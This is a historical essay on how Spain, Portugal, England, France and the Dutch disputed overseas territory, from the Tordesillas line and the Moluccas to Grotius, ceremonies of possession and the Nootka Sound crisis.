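For about twenty-five years this uncertainty did little harm. Nobody had settled the part of the north coast where the line was thought to run, and Harrisse considers that three or four degrees either way mattered little in practice there. The two crowns argued seriously about the line only once it affected a valuable place on the other side of the world.

### The Moluccas

The Moluccas, a group of small islands in what is now Indonesia, were the only known source of cloves in the early sixteenth century. Portuguese forces took Malacca, the main port on the way there, in 1511, and the first Portuguese ships reached the region the following year.

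The treaty had no clause for captains who sailed in opposite directions and met in Asia. Ferrer had told Ferdinand and Isabella in 1495 that Castile could keep going west as far as the Arabian gulf and own whatever its ships reached first. On this reading, the line marked where each side's exploration began, and Portugal was ahead in reaching new lands. In 1514 Portugal obtained a bull from Pope Leo X that granted it past and future discoveries everywhere, including parts then unknown.

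Castile then adopted a different reading, in which the line continued over the poles and cut the globe in half. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese navigator who had moved to Castile, persuaded its young king, Charles, that the Moluccas lay in the Castilian half. Charles, who soon became Emperor Charles V, paid for a voyage there. Magellan died on the way, but his ships reached the islands from the east in November 1521.

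If the line is a full circle, moving one side of it moves the other. If it runs through the Atlantic at 47° W, the opposite meridian is 133° E, and Portugal's half extends eastward from the first to the second. Moving the Atlantic line three degrees west gives Portugal three more degrees of Brazil, but it also moves the opposite meridian to 130° E, and Portugal loses three degrees of Asia. A Spanish official, Alonso de Zuazo, overlooked this in 1518 when he complained to Charles that Portugal held more than two hundred leagues of Brazil, though it was entitled to thirty at most, and took more than 20,000 ducats a year from it in dyewood and slaves. He added that Malacca, a city of 25,000 people, also belonged to Castile. As Harrisse observes, a line that gave Castile more of Brazil would have given it less of Asia.

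Modern maps place the Moluccas at about 127° E, so every line in the two tables above puts them in Portugal's half. For the islands to fall in Castile's half, the Atlantic line would have had to run west of about 52½° W. But in the 1520s nobody could measure the islands' longitude well enough to prove which half they were in.

### Charles's argument and the meeting of 1524

Portugal's ambassadors demanded that Charles hand over the Moluccas first and argue afterwards. He refused, and explained why in a December 1523 letter to his envoy in Portugal, which appears in English in Project Gutenberg's *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*. He argued that a captain who had only seen a land had not found it in the sense of the treaty, because "to find required possession". He based this on the clause requiring a crown that found land on the wrong side of the line to surrender it, since a crown cannot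 surrender what it does not hold. He said his own men had taken possession of the Moluccas, so Portugal would have to sue him for them, and he could keep them in the meantime.

This argument was ingenious, but it was hard to reconcile with Castile's own claim, under the bulls, to lands that no European had seen. Charles's claim to undisturbed possession was also doubtful, since the Portuguese had begun a stone fort on Ternate, one of the islands, in 1522. Neither crown invited the islands' own rulers to the talks.

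Charles also offered two compromises. Experts could decide the boundary while both crowns kept their ships at home, or while both sent ships as they pleased. The ambassadors replied that they had no authority to accept anything less than the islands. But two months later the new king of Portugal, John III, agreed to something close to the first offer. Under the Treaty of Vitoria of 19 February 1524, each crown would appoint three astronomers and three pilots to decide where the line ran, and three lawyers to decide who possessed the Moluccas. They were to finish by the end of May, and until then neither crown would send ships to trade in the Moluccas.

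The delegates first met on 11 April, on a bridge over the river Caya, which formed the border between Badajoz in Castile and Elvas in Portugal. They swore to put aside love, fear, hatred and self-interest. Fernando Columbus, the admiral's son, then proposed that they begin with the size of the earth. He wanted to count about 14⅙ leagues to a degree, as his father had, which makes the globe 5,100 leagues round. Such a small globe would have helped Castile, because captains measured their voyages in leagues, and a given distance covers more of a smaller globe. At 17½ leagues to a degree, the globe is 6,300 leagues round, and the true distance eastward from a line at 47° W to the Moluccas is about 3,050 leagues. That is just under half of the way round, but it would be about 60% of the way round a globe of 5,100 leagues.

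The experts did not vote on his proposal. Three of his Spanish colleagues recommended 17½ leagues per degree instead, and placed the Atlantic line slightly more than 22 degrees west of Santo Antão. A globe brought by the Portuguese showed it 21½ degrees from the island. The two sides therefore differed by less than a degree on the line the treaty had actually described, but they still failed to agree. Each used maps and globes that placed the Moluccas in its own half.

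Harrisse blames the Portuguese experts, who could not push the line west to gain more of Brazil without risking the Moluccas. But the Spanish experts faced the same problem in reverse, and the rules of the meeting gave neither side much reason to compromise. Each crown appointed half the judges, and no umpire could break a tie.

### The sale at Zaragoza

In 1525 Charles sent seven ships and 450 men to occupy the Moluccas. The survivors built a fort on Tidore, next to Ternate, and fought the Portuguese from there for years. But Charles was short of money for a war against France, and his captains had not found a way to sail home from the islands across the Pacific. Marriages had also brought the two royal families closer. John III married Charles's sister in 1525, and Charles married John's sister a year later.

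On 22 April 1529, at Zaragoza, Charles sold John III his claim for 350,000 ducats, about seventeen times what Zuazo had thought Portugal earned from Brazil in a year. The negotiators drew a new line 297½ leagues, or 17 degrees, east of the Moluccas, and Portugal was to have everything in Asia west of it. Those distances give exactly 17½ leagues to a degree, so the negotiators had evidently adopted the Spanish figure from Badajoz.

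Charles could cancel the sale at any time by returning the money, and each crown would then have the same rights as before. Neither king had to admit that his geographers were wrong. John paid to end the dispute, and Charles, who never repaid him, received cash for islands he could not easily use.

The negotiators did not mention the line in the Atlantic. Harrisse calculates that the new line, if continued round the globe, would have passed through the sea just off the easternmost part of Brazil and left Portugal none of the mainland. No one insisted on extending it, and the old line stayed in use on the American side. This gave Portugal roughly 191 degrees of the globe and Castile 169. The crowns dropped the theory of two equal halves once it had served its purpose.

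Castile did not always respect the new line either. The Philippines lay well to the west of it, on Portugal's side, but Spain began to settle them in 1565. The islands had no spices, and Portugal put up little opposition.

### From the line to possession

Between 1580 and 1640 one king ruled both Spain and Portugal, and settlers from Brazil moved far inland across the Tordesillas line. By the eighteenth century the Portuguese held much of the Amazon basin, which lay on the Spanish side of the line under any plausible length of the league. They also had a settlement called Sacramento on the River Plate, opposite Buenos Aires, and the two crowns had fought over it for decades.

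In the Treaty of Madrid of 13 January 1750, Spain and Portugal renounced the line of Tordesillas, the sale at Zaragoza, Alexander's bull and any future use of imaginary lines. In general, each crown would keep what it already held, and the border would follow rivers and mountains that local people could recognise. Portugal kept the Amazon lands, and Spain kept the Philippines. The crowns also promised to help each other if a third power attacked their colonies in South America.

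In the one large exchange, Portugal gave up Sacramento and received the territory of seven mission towns east of the Uruguay River, whose Guaraní inhabitants went to war rather than leave. Under the new rule, land still counted as possessed only if one of the two crowns held it.

Spain and Portugal annulled the Treaty of Madrid in 1761. But their new border agreement, signed at San Ildefonso in 1777, kept much of the Madrid settlement and left Portugal with most of the Amazon.

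## How France, England and the Dutch rejected the grant and kept discovery

By the time Spain and Portugal gave up the line in 1750, other European rulers had been ignoring it for more than two centuries. The bull and the treaty had left those rulers no share of the new lands, but they wanted territory overseas too and needed a reason for rivals to leave them in possession of it. They therefore attacked the pope's authority and kept the parts of his rule that suited them.

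### Henry VII and John Cabot

England began claiming land by discovery, despite the papal grant, while it was still a Catholic country. On 5 March 1496 Henry VII gave the Venetian navigator John Cabot and his three sons letters patent, an open royal grant. The English text, in the University of Bristol's *First Letters Patent granted by Henry VII to John Cabot* (2004), allows them to sail with five ships, at their own expense, in "the eastern, western and northern sea". They could look for any lands of "heathens and infidels" that had been "unknown to all Christians". If they found a town or castle, they could raise the king's banner over it and "conquer, occupy and possess" it as his vassals. Henry would get a fifth of the profits, and his other subjects could not go there without the Cabots' licence.

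Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador reads "unknown to all Christians" in Henry VII's patent to Cabot as barring him from lands Spain and Portugal had already discovered. Henry also left the southern sea out of the patent. He was therefore willing to respect the two crowns' discoveries, but not Alexander's grant of lands still to be found. An unknown coast in the north-west belonged to Castile under the bull and to Henry under the patent.

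Cabot reached such a coast, probably Newfoundland, in 1497. In 1498 Pedro de Ayala, one of the two envoys whom Ferdinand and Isabella had sent to Lisbon in 1493, told Henry in London that the land belonged to the Spanish monarchs. Ayala reported home that Henry did not like the argument.

### Clement VII, Francis I and Adam's will

Francis I of France seems to have begun by asking Pope Clement VII to read the bull more narrowly. The two met in the autumn of 1533 at Marseille, where Francis's son Henry married Catherine de' Medici, a young relative of the pope. Historians of New France report that Clement agreed that Alexander's grant covered only lands already known in 1493, not lands that other crowns discovered later. Jean Le Veneur, a bishop who supported Jacques Cartier's plan to explore North America, reportedly arranged this.

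The evidence is thin because the story rests on later accounts, not on any known papal ruling. The reading is also hard to square with Alexander's grant of undiscovered lands. But Clement had a family reason to please Francis, and Alexander had also had reasons to please Ferdinand. Cartier sailed the following April.

By 1540 Francis was preparing to send settlers to Canada, and Charles V objected. Francis is famous for replying that he would like to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. The remark survives only at second hand. In January 1541 the cardinal of Toledo wrote to Charles that Francis had said the sun warmed him as well as others, and that he wanted to see how Adam had divided the world. Bernal Díaz, a soldier who had fought under Cortés in Mexico, told a similar story decades later in his history, but connected it with Aztec treasure that French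 raiders captured in the 1520s. The cardinal's letter is much closer to the event, so Francis probably did make a joke of this kind, though he is unlikely to have used the neat wording found in modern books.

According to Spanish diplomatic letters from the same months, Francis also argued more seriously that popes had spiritual authority but could not distribute lands among kings, and that seeing a coast from a ship did not amount to possessing it. He still kept Alexander's exception for lands held by Christian princes. In January 1541 he commissioned the Sieur de Roberval to settle Canada and other lands that no Christian prince possessed. Cartier had already visited Hochelaga, a fortified town on the site of Montreal. Francis did not suggest that Adam's will gave its people a share, although Christians believed that they too were Adam's heirs.

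### Elizabeth I and the Spanish ambassador

After Francis Drake returned from his voyage round the world in September 1580 with a great deal of stolen Spanish silver, the Spanish ambassador, Bernardino de Mendoza, demanded it back. William Camden, in *Annales Rerum Gestarum Angliae et Hiberniae Regnante Elizabetha* (1615 and 1625), attributes a reply to Elizabeth I. She said the Spaniards had brought the trouble on themselves by shutting her subjects out of trade with the Indies. She did not accept that the pope could bind princes who owed him no obedience, or give Spain the New World as if it were his. She also denied that Spain gained ownership by touching at a few places on the coast, building some huts and naming a river or a cape. She concluded that other princes could trade there and settle colonies wherever Spaniards did not live.

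Camden published this thirty-five years after the event. In a dispatch of 16 October 1580, which British History Online prints in English, Mendoza told his king that Elizabeth had not yet given him an audience, and that he suspected she was hiding part of the plunder and waiting to see how her negotiations for a French alliance turned out. If she gave him this answer in person, she must have done so later. Camden had access to the papers of Lord Burghley, her chief minister, and may have worked from a record of what she said. But the speech is so tidy that it may be his own summary of the arguments English officials used, which makes it better evidence of England's position than of Elizabeth's words.

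In Camden's version, Elizabeth requires more of Spain to support a claim than Henry VII did. Henry had kept Cabot away from any land known to Christians, whereas Elizabeth would respect Spain's claim only to places where Spaniards lived. She also assumes that Englishmen may settle in the rest, although other people lived in much of it.

### The patents from Gilbert to Virginia

Elizabeth had already used this standard in her own grants. In June 1578 she gave Sir Humphrey Gilbert, a soldier and promoter of voyages, six years to found a colony. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, he had earlier proposed seizing an island in the West Indies and capturing foreign fishing boats off Newfoundland. The court had not supported these proposals, and a patent for land that no European held was less provocative. Gilbert drowned in 1583. In March 1584 Elizabeth gave a similar patent to his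 half-brother Walter Raleigh, and in 1606 her successor, James I, chartered two companies to settle the coast then called Virginia.

The table compares the exception in Alexander's bull with those in the English grants. The entry for Gilbert comes from the official summary on British History Online, the wording for Raleigh from Virtual Jamestown's *The letters patents, granted by the Queenes Majestie to M. Walter Ralegh*, and the wording for Virginia from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Charter of Virginia (1606)*.

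| Grant | Land that the grantee could not take |
|---|---|
| *Inter caetera*, dated 4 May 1493 | Land "in the actual possession of any Christian king or prince" by Christmas 1492 |
| Cabot, 1496 | Land already known to any Christian |
| Gilbert, 1578 | Land "possessed by any Christian Prince or people" |
| Raleigh, 1584 | Land "actually possessed of any Christian prince" or "inhabited by Christian people" |
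| Virginia, 1606 | Land "now actually possessed by any christian prince or people" |

Elizabeth's and James's grants were closer to Alexander's wording than Henry's had been, although England had by then left the Catholic Church. Like Alexander, they excluded lands already held by Christian rulers and expected to find organised societies. Elizabeth gave Raleigh the soil of all the "Cities, Castles, Townes, Villages" that he might discover and possess. James also kept the missionary purpose, writing of spreading Christianity among people living in "darkness and miserable ignorance".

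Alexander, however, had counted only possession before 1493, whereas the English counted possession at the time of each grant. Spanish towns founded since Columbus therefore had some protection, but Spain had no claim to places it had not yet reached. Read literally, the English patents might also have protected a native people who had become Christian before the grant, as the bull could not, but neither monarch provided for that case.

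The crown also took the pope's place as the source of the right. Alexander had claimed to bind every Christian, on pain of excommunication, but Elizabeth could command only her own subjects, so she authorised Raleigh to use force against everyone else. He could expel anyone who tried to settle without his permission within two hundred leagues (about 600 miles) of any place where his people settled in the next six years. He could also seize ships that came to trade without his licence, except those of friendly nations that were fishing off Newfoundland or had been driven in by storms.

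Possession therefore mattered more, because the size of Raleigh's zone depended on where his people lived. But even a very small settlement could support a huge claim. Raleigh's colonists landed at Roanoke Island, in what is now North Carolina, in 1585. The Spanish fort at St Augustine in Florida was roughly 530 miles away, well inside the zone. Elizabeth had exempted earlier settlements only if they belonged to a Christian prince "in amitie with us". Spain and England were at war by the end of that year, so the exemption no longer covered St Augustine.

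James wrote a version of the rule for his own subjects. The London company could settle between 34° and 41° north and the Plymouth company between 38° and 45°, so both could settle between 38° and 41°. Whichever settled there second had to stay at least a hundred miles from the other. Each company's first settlement gave it fifty miles of coast in either direction and all the land for a hundred miles inland, about 10,000 square miles.

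This worked between the companies because both answered to James, but no one had authority over both James and the king of France. Henry IV had granted the coast from 40° to 46° to the Sieur de Monts in 1603, and the French had a post at Port Royal, in what is now Nova Scotia, by 1605. James's exception covered the post, but the two grants still overlapped by five degrees.

Elizabeth and James tried to prevent their subjects from starting wars. If Raleigh robbed the subjects of a friendly ruler and refused to compensate them, Elizabeth could declare him and his colony outside her protection, and any prince would then be free to attack them. She addressed this promise to "all Christian kings, princes, and states", and James repeated it in 1606. Neither set out a way for the inhabitants to complain of robbery.

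### Hakluyt's case for an English title

Richard Hakluyt, a clergyman who collected accounts of voyages, wrote the fullest argument for Raleigh's project. In January 1584 he was at the English embassy in Paris, gathering information about America. He reported in a letter that month, summarised by British History Online, that the admiral of France and the cardinal of Bourbon had considered sending ships and friars to settle in North America, but he thought they were in no hurry. Later that year he wrote the *Discourse of Western Planting* to persuade Elizabeth that England should get there first.

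Hakluyt argued that England had a better title than Spain to the coast from Florida to the Arctic Circle because Cabot had seen the American mainland in 1497, about a year before Columbus did. He also cited the legend of Madoc, a Welsh prince said to have sailed to America in the twelfth century.

Hakluyt then attacked the bull. He argued that Christ had said his kingdom was not of this world and had refused to divide an inheritance between two brothers, so a pope who claimed to act in Christ's name could not divide the earth between two kings. He added that Alexander was a Spaniard and therefore hardly impartial, and that if the pope cared about the inhabitants' souls, he should have sent them preachers. That last argument concerned the pope's duty to the inhabitants, and Hakluyt did not conclude that they could refuse an English colony.

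England had done almost nothing with Cabot's discovery for nearly ninety years, which weakened his case. If a brief visit and a few names gave Spain no title, Cabot's voyage gave England none either. Edward Hayes, who had captained one of Gilbert's ships in 1583, faced the same difficulty in *Sir Humphrey Gilbert's Voyage*. He thought Cabot's discovery gave England a better right than France to the northern coasts, and he complained that the French had renamed places the English had found. Yet he also admitted "the little we yet do actually possess therein".

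English writers therefore used discovery against France, which had come later, and possession against Spain, which had come earlier. The two arguments were inconsistent, but each relied on a standard that the rival in question also used in its own disputes.

### Grotius on the East Indies

The Dutch were fighting for independence from the king of Spain, who since 1580 had also been king of Portugal, and they wanted to trade in Asian ports that Portugal claimed. In 1603 a Dutch captain seized the *Santa Catarina*, a Portuguese ship with a valuable cargo, near Singapore. The Dutch East India Company hired a lawyer, Hugo Grotius, to defend such seizures, and he wrote a treatise on the law of prize. One chapter appeared anonymously in 1609 as *Mare liberum* ("The Free Sea").

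Grotius began from the principle that any nation may sail to another and trade with it if both are willing. Portugal could therefore keep the Dutch out only if it owned the East Indies or the sea on the way there, so Grotius considered how it might have acquired either.

Grotius argued, as Charles V had in the dispute over the Moluccas, that discovery gave Portugal no title without possession, because to find a thing is to take hold of it. The Portuguese held some forts in the East Indies, but in much of the region they traded by permission of the local rulers and even paid them tribute.

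Grotius argued that discovery, even when followed by possession, gives a right only to things that have no owner. Java, Ceylon and the Moluccas had their own kings, laws and property. Following Vitoria, he denied that people lose their property because they are not Christian. He added that Europeans had known of India since antiquity, so the Portuguese could hardly claim to have discovered it.

Grotius argued that the pope's grant gave Portugal no title. He agreed with Vitoria that the lands were not the pope's to give, and added that even a real owner has to hand a thing over to complete a gift, which Alexander had not done. If Spain and Portugal had asked Alexander to settle their quarrel, his decision bound only them. Grotius also rejected conquest as a title, because Portugal had not conquered most of these places and had no just cause for war against them. He finished by arguing that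 no one could own the open sea.

The argument that the inhabitants already own their land has broader consequences than the other attacks on Portugal's title. If the Javanese own Java, no European can acquire it by discovery, and the membership test is wrong. The other arguments would defeat Portugal's claim but still allow a Dutch claim based on actual settlement. Of the opponents of the papal grant considered here, only Grotius cited the inhabitants' rights as a reason to reject it.

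Historians disagree about how much it matters that Grotius was working for the company. Weststeijn's 2016 book review, *Benjamin Straumann, Roman Law in the State of Nature*, describes how scholars since 2002 have come to see Grotius as a colonial propagandist. Straumann, a Swiss legal historian, objects that the origin of an argument cannot show that it is false, and traces Grotius's ideas to Cicero and Roman law. Weststeijn finds Straumann persuasive about the Roman sources, but points out that Straumann himself calls the treatise a legal defence of the company's military expansion. Straumann is right about the logic, but the company's interest helps predict which of Grotius's conclusions the Dutch would follow once they had something of their own to protect.

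### What the Dutch did

Fitzmaurice notes in *Sovereignty, Property and Empire, 1500–2000* that the Dutch relied heavily on treaties in Asia. This fitted Grotius's theory, since only an owner can make a contract about what he owns. But the Dutch East India Company's treaties often required local rulers to sell their spices to no one else. English negotiators objected at conferences in London in 1613 and The Hague in 1615, and quoted *Mare liberum* against the Dutch. Grotius, who was there for the Dutch side, answered that trade was free until people agreed to limit it, and that the islanders had done so by contract.

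The Dutch had cited the islanders' ownership in 1609 to argue that Portugal could not shut them out, and they now cited it to justify shutting out the English. The rulers who signed had more standing than anyone gave the inhabitants of Virginia, because the Dutch needed the rulers' consent, at least formally. However, the company decided when the rulers had broken their promises. In 1621, after the people of the Banda Islands had gone on selling nutmeg to others, the company conquered the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the population.

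The Dutch used discovery openly in America. In March 1614 the States General, the Dutch Republic's governing assembly, promised anyone who discovered new lands or harbours the sole right to make the next four voyages there. That October it applied the promise to a group of merchants trading between 40° and 45° north, a region it called New Netherland. The arrangement, in which the inhabitants had no part, bound only Dutch traders and depended on who had arrived first.

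Dutch officials again argued from the inhabitants' ownership in 1632, after English officials detained a ship from New Netherland at Plymouth. They said that the Indians owned the land and had sold it to the Dutch. Charles I's government replied that the Indians had no settled homes and so had nothing to sell, and that England had discovered the country first. The Dutch had also based their claim on a discovery, Henry Hudson's voyage of 1609, and each government recognized the inhabitants' title only as far as it helped its case.

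Cavanagh (2016), in *Companies, Private International Law, and Diplomacy in the Atlantic World*, studied English, French, Dutch and Swedish companies in Ireland, North America and South Africa between 1603 and 1673. He found that the companies all combined several kinds of claim, against other Europeans and against the inhabitants, and concluded that there was "never a clean formula" for acquiring territory. Contracts and other private-law methods were more practical locally than theories of sovereignty, and force usually decided the matter.

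### One doctrine or several arguments?

The American legal scholar Robert J. Miller holds that all this amounted to a single doctrine of discovery. In *Native America, Discovered and Conquered* (2006) he divides it into ten elements, including first discovery, actual occupation, Christianity, conquest and the discoverer's exclusive right to buy native land. He traces the doctrine from the papal grants through the English charters to the law of the United States. Campaigners often present the documents this way too. The website Doctrine of Discovery, for example, includes Cabot's patent in its collection.

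Fitzmaurice describes several arguments that changed over time. Explorers and politicians continued to claim land by discovery, he writes, but jurists insisted that an original title came from occupation, the taking of something that belongs to nobody. Other titles came from conquest or from an owner who gave up the land. Spain openly acknowledged its conquests, whereas the English, French and Dutch tended to claim that inhabited land belonged to no one. Governments combined these arguments even when they contradicted one another. Critics of empire also used the occupation argument, since land that already had an owner could not be acquired that way. Cavanagh argues that some of the history written to support Indigenous land claims in court is more faithful to the needs of the case than to the archives.

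Miller's list includes discovery, occupation and conquest. A crown that could choose among them could justify almost any claim, so the doctrine would have done little to settle disputes between crowns. Fitzmaurice's account of how claimants gained title fits the sources better. Henry VII respected mere knowledge of a place, Elizabeth demanded settlement, and the Dutch used contracts or discovery as it suited them.

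But Miller is right that one part hardly changed from Alexander's bull to James's charter. Rulers who agreed on little else held that possession by Christians barred their claims and that possession by anyone else did not. James used this formula again when he described the Virginia grant in the University of Bern's *Second Charter of Virginia (1609)*. Grotius gave a good reason to abandon it, but his own government did so only when it needed to answer a rival.

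Virginia's founders were not confident that any of these arguments would withstand public scrutiny. According to Fitzmaurice, they discussed in the colony's first year whether to justify taking the land, and decided it was more prudent to say nothing.

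## What counted as proof of a claim

A crown that claimed a coast had to convince its rivals that the coast was taken. This was hard because most claims covered far more land than the claimant's people had ever seen. The historian Lauren Benton points out in *Anomalies of Empire* that European empires claimed vast territories but mainly controlled narrow bands of them. To claim the rest, a crown had to rely on signs and papers, such as a cross, a map, a notary's certificate or a deed from a local ruler.

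### Crosses, pillars and a piece of turf

Symbolic possession is a ceremony or marker meant to show rivals that land is taken. When Columbus landed in the Bahamas on 12 October 1492, he unfurled the royal banner and called on the fleet's notary to witness that he was taking possession. He wrote afterwards that nobody had contradicted him. The islanders who were watching knew no Spanish, so their silence was not evidence of what they wanted, but reporting it made his claim look stronger.

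To mark their claims, Portuguese captains carried stone pillars topped with a cross and bearing the royal arms and an inscription. Diogo Cão set one up at the mouth of the Congo in the early 1480s, and others followed down the African coast. The Spanish read aloud the Requirement, which Palacios Rubios wrote in 1513. It ended with a request that the notary present give them a signed certificate of the reading.

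In July 1534 Jacques Cartier raised a thirty-foot cross at Gaspé, on the Gulf of St Lawrence, to claim the country for France. It bore the French arms and the words "Long live the King of France", written in French for other Europeans to read. Donnacona, a local leader, paddled out to the ship, pointed at the cross and made a long speech. Cartier understood him to mean that the country was his and that the French should have asked him first. The French brought Donnacona aboard and told him by signs that the cross was only a landmark to help them find the harbour again.

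In August 1583, Sir Humphrey Gilbert summoned the English and other European merchants who were at St John's, Newfoundland, for the fishing to witness his claim to the land. According to Edward Hayes, who was present, Gilbert received a rod and a piece of turf, as a buyer of land did in England, and put up the arms of England, engraved in lead, on a wooden pillar. He left within weeks, and the English did not settle in Newfoundland until 1610.

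Most markers stood where rivals were unlikely to see them, and some were buried, like the inscribed lead plates that the French officer Céloron de Blainville left along the Ohio River in 1749. To use a ceremony or marker in a dispute, a government needed a written record of it, and claimants took care to produce one.

### Did rivals accept the ceremonies?

Patricia Seed (1995) argues in *Ceremonies of Possession in Europe's Conquest of the New World, 1492–1640* that each nation had its own way of taking possession, based on its laws and habits at home. The English relied on houses, gardens and fences, because people in England showed ownership of land by living on it and enclosing it. The French preferred processions and tried to get the inhabitants to take part. The Spanish made a speech called the Requirement. The Portuguese relied on their skill in navigation and recorded the positions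 of the places they reached, and the Dutch followed their example with careful charts and descriptions. On Seed's account, an act that seemed conclusive to one nation could look meaningless to another, which would explain why Elizabeth, in Camden's version, scoffed at Spaniards for building huts and naming capes.

Three American scholars of international law, Arthur Keller, Oliver Lissitzyn and Frederick Mann, had taken a different view in *Creation of Rights of Sovereignty through Symbolic Acts, 1400–1800* (1938). They surveyed four centuries of practice and concluded that a formal ceremony gave title to a land, but merely seeing it did not. They argued that governments generally treated the ceremony as sufficient, and that a crown did not have to send settlers afterwards to keep its right.

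Gilbert's turf and lead arms fit this account better than they fit Seed's, since he was an Englishman who performed a ceremony without a house or fence. Francis Drake did something similar in California in 1579, when he nailed up a metal plate with Elizabeth's name on it. The crosses, royal arms and inscriptions of different nations also look too alike to have been understood only by the nation that used them.

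A captain's report of a ceremony is evidence of what his own government thought useful, but much weaker evidence that a rival accepted the ceremony. Charles V, Francis I and the Dutch all argued, when it suited them, that a claimant must actually possess the land. Keller and his colleagues are probably right that governments considered a ceremony enough to found their own claims, but Seed explains better why they were unimpressed by their rivals' claims.

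### Roman law as a stock of arguments

Claimants who had to defend a ceremony or a settlement often turned to Roman property law, which educated men across Europe knew. Under that law, the first person to take a thing without an owner (*res nullius*) acquired it by occupation. The *Institutes*, the emperor Justinian's textbook, gives the example of wild beasts, birds and fish, which belong to whoever catches them. Some writers extended this rule to land.

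*Prescription and Empire from Justinian to Grotius* (Cavanagh 2016) defines prescription as the creation of a legal right by the passage of time. If someone holds a thing openly for long enough and the earlier owner does not object, the holder gains a valid right to it. The medieval English law book *Bracton* justifies this on the ground that time runs against those who are idle and careless of their rights. Seed uses the same word for a claim made by decree.

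Occupation requires that the land had no owner, while prescription assumes that it may have had one who lost the right by failing to assert it. A claimant who used both for the same coast was contradicting himself, but he had a second argument if one failed. According to Cavanagh, companies in North America invoked prescription for their forts, ports and hinterland even early in settlement, when little time had passed.

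Lawyers could also use these arguments against their own side. In 1564 the Spanish jurist Fernando Vázquez de Menchaca wrote that many Portuguese believed their king had acquired the sole right to sail to the Indies by prescription, and that ordinary Spaniards believed much the same about Spain. He called both opinions insane, and Grotius later quoted him approvingly.

Benton and Benjamin Straumann, the historian who traced Grotius's ideas to Roman law, examine this habit of borrowing in *Acquiring Empire by Law* (2010). Historians had disagreed about whether Europeans routinely treated inhabited land as ownerless (*res nullius*) or more often recognised that the inhabitants owned it. Benton and Straumann answer that agents of empire drew on Roman law unsystematically, as a stock of arguments. The people who explicitly defined ownerless land were mainly critics of empire. The agents collected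 whatever signs might help, because a claim only had to be better than a rival's.

When James Cook claimed eastern Australia in 1770, he named no legal doctrine in his journal. He wrote that the Dutch had the honour of discovering the western side, and that he believed no European had seen the eastern coast before him. He had met people at several places on that coast, but he considered only other Europeans when deciding which part he could claim.

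The meaning of occupation also changed. Fitzmaurice explains that for medieval writers it meant taking a thing with the hands. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, John Locke and others argued that a person acquired land by using and improving it, not just by taking it. This argument favored countries with many farmers on the land over countries whose claims rested on charts.

### The Hudson and the Connecticut

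The Dutch claim to New Netherland began when Hudson sailed up the river now named after him for the Dutch East India Company. In 1614 Adriaen Block explored the Connecticut River, and a group of merchants used a map based on his voyages to support their request for a trading monopoly, which they won that year. The Dutch then built trading posts, and in 1626 they bought Manhattan from its inhabitants for goods worth sixty guilders.

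England based its claim on Cabot's voyage and James I's patents, and countered that Hudson was an Englishman. In 1622, ten years before the dispute over the detained ship, the English ambassador at The Hague complained about the Dutch settlement.

The argument became more practical in the Connecticut valley. In June 1633 the Dutch bought land at what is now Hartford from the Pequots, who had recently conquered the area, and built a small fort called the House of Hope. That autumn a ship from the English colony at Plymouth sailed up the river with the frame of a house ready to assemble. The Dutch threatened to fire but did not. The English landed a few miles upstream, at Windsor, on land they had bought from a leader whom the Pequots had driven out and the English had brought back. William Bradford, Plymouth's governor for much of this period, wrote that the Dutch later sent about seventy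 armed men to remove the house, but that the men found it well defended and went home.

The Dutch and the English could each show that they had bought the land. The Dutch deed was valid if conquest had made the Pequots the owners; otherwise the English deed was. Neither side had an independent reason to prefer one view of the conquest, and each adopted the view that made its own seller the rightful owner.

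A deed was still worth having because it was cheap, dated and signed, and it showed that the buyer had been there and that someone with a plausible right had agreed. But relying on a deed was dangerous for a crown that also claimed land by discovery, because people who could sell to the Dutch could also have refused to sell, or sold to the English. Claimants tried to remove that danger by asserting an exclusive right to buy.

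The English won the dispute on the Connecticut River by outnumbering the Dutch. From 1635 hundreds of English farmers moved into the valley from Massachusetts and began ploughing land that the Dutch claimed around the House of Hope. David de Vries, a Dutch sea captain who visited in 1639, complained to the English governor at Hartford. The governor replied that the Dutch had done nothing with the land for years and that it was a sin to leave such good soil uncultivated. The English were occupying the land in the newer sense, and the Dutch garrison could not counter that.

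In 1650 Peter Stuyvesant, the governor of New Netherland, went to Hartford to negotiate a boundary with the English. Each side chose two arbitrators, and Stuyvesant chose two Englishmen in Dutch territory, so four Englishmen drew the boundary. They left the Dutch the land they actually held at Hartford and gave the rest of the valley to the English, along with eastern Long Island. The States General ratified the agreement, but the English government never did.

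Charles II ignored the agreement in 1664, when he granted the whole region to his brother James, Duke of York, and sent four ships and several hundred soldiers to take it. Stuyvesant sent the English commander a written defence of the Dutch title based on discovery, long possession and purchase from the native owners. By most of the standards that English writers had used against Spain, the Dutch case was better than England's. Stuyvesant surrendered within days because the townspeople of New Amsterdam would not fight. In the peace of 1667 each country kept what it then held. The Dutch recaptured the colony in 1673 and gave it back the next year.

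### Nootka Sound

Nootka Sound is an inlet on the west coast of Vancouver Island, where the Mowachaht people and their leader Maquinna traded sea-otter furs that sold for high prices in China. In May 1789 the Spanish officer Esteban José Martínez arrived to occupy it. He performed a ceremony of possession, built a small fort and seized several British trading ships.

Spain claimed the coast by treaty, by acts of possession and by long, unchallenged dominion. But its evidence for Nootka itself was thin. Juan Pérez had anchored outside the sound in 1774, with orders to take possession where he could, but had not managed to land. James Cook spent a month there in 1778 and recorded that one of his visitors was wearing two silver spoons, apparently Spanish. Martínez, who had sailed with Pérez, said a visitor to Pérez's ship had stolen them from him, so Cook's account became evidence that Spaniards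 had come first.

The British relied on Cook and on John Meares, a trader who said he had bought land from Maquinna in 1788 for a pair of pistols and built a house on it. Meares was a poor witness because he had been trading under the Portuguese flag to avoid the British monopoly companies, and he had good reason to exaggerate because he was claiming damages. Two American captains who had been at Nootka later told the Spanish that the house was a small hut and had disappeared before Martínez came. Maquinna denied selling Meares any land, though he said this while the Spanish were his neighbours and hosts.

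None of this decided the quarrel. The British government under William Pitt answered that only actual occupation gave a right, and prepared a large fleet. Spain asked France for help under the alliance between their royal families, but France was in the middle of a revolution, and Spain concluded that it could not rely on French support. In October 1790 Spain signed a convention promising to return the land and buildings that Martínez had taken. British subjects could now sail, trade and settle on the Pacific coast in places that Spain had not occupied, but they had to stay at least ten leagues from coasts that Spain did occupy.

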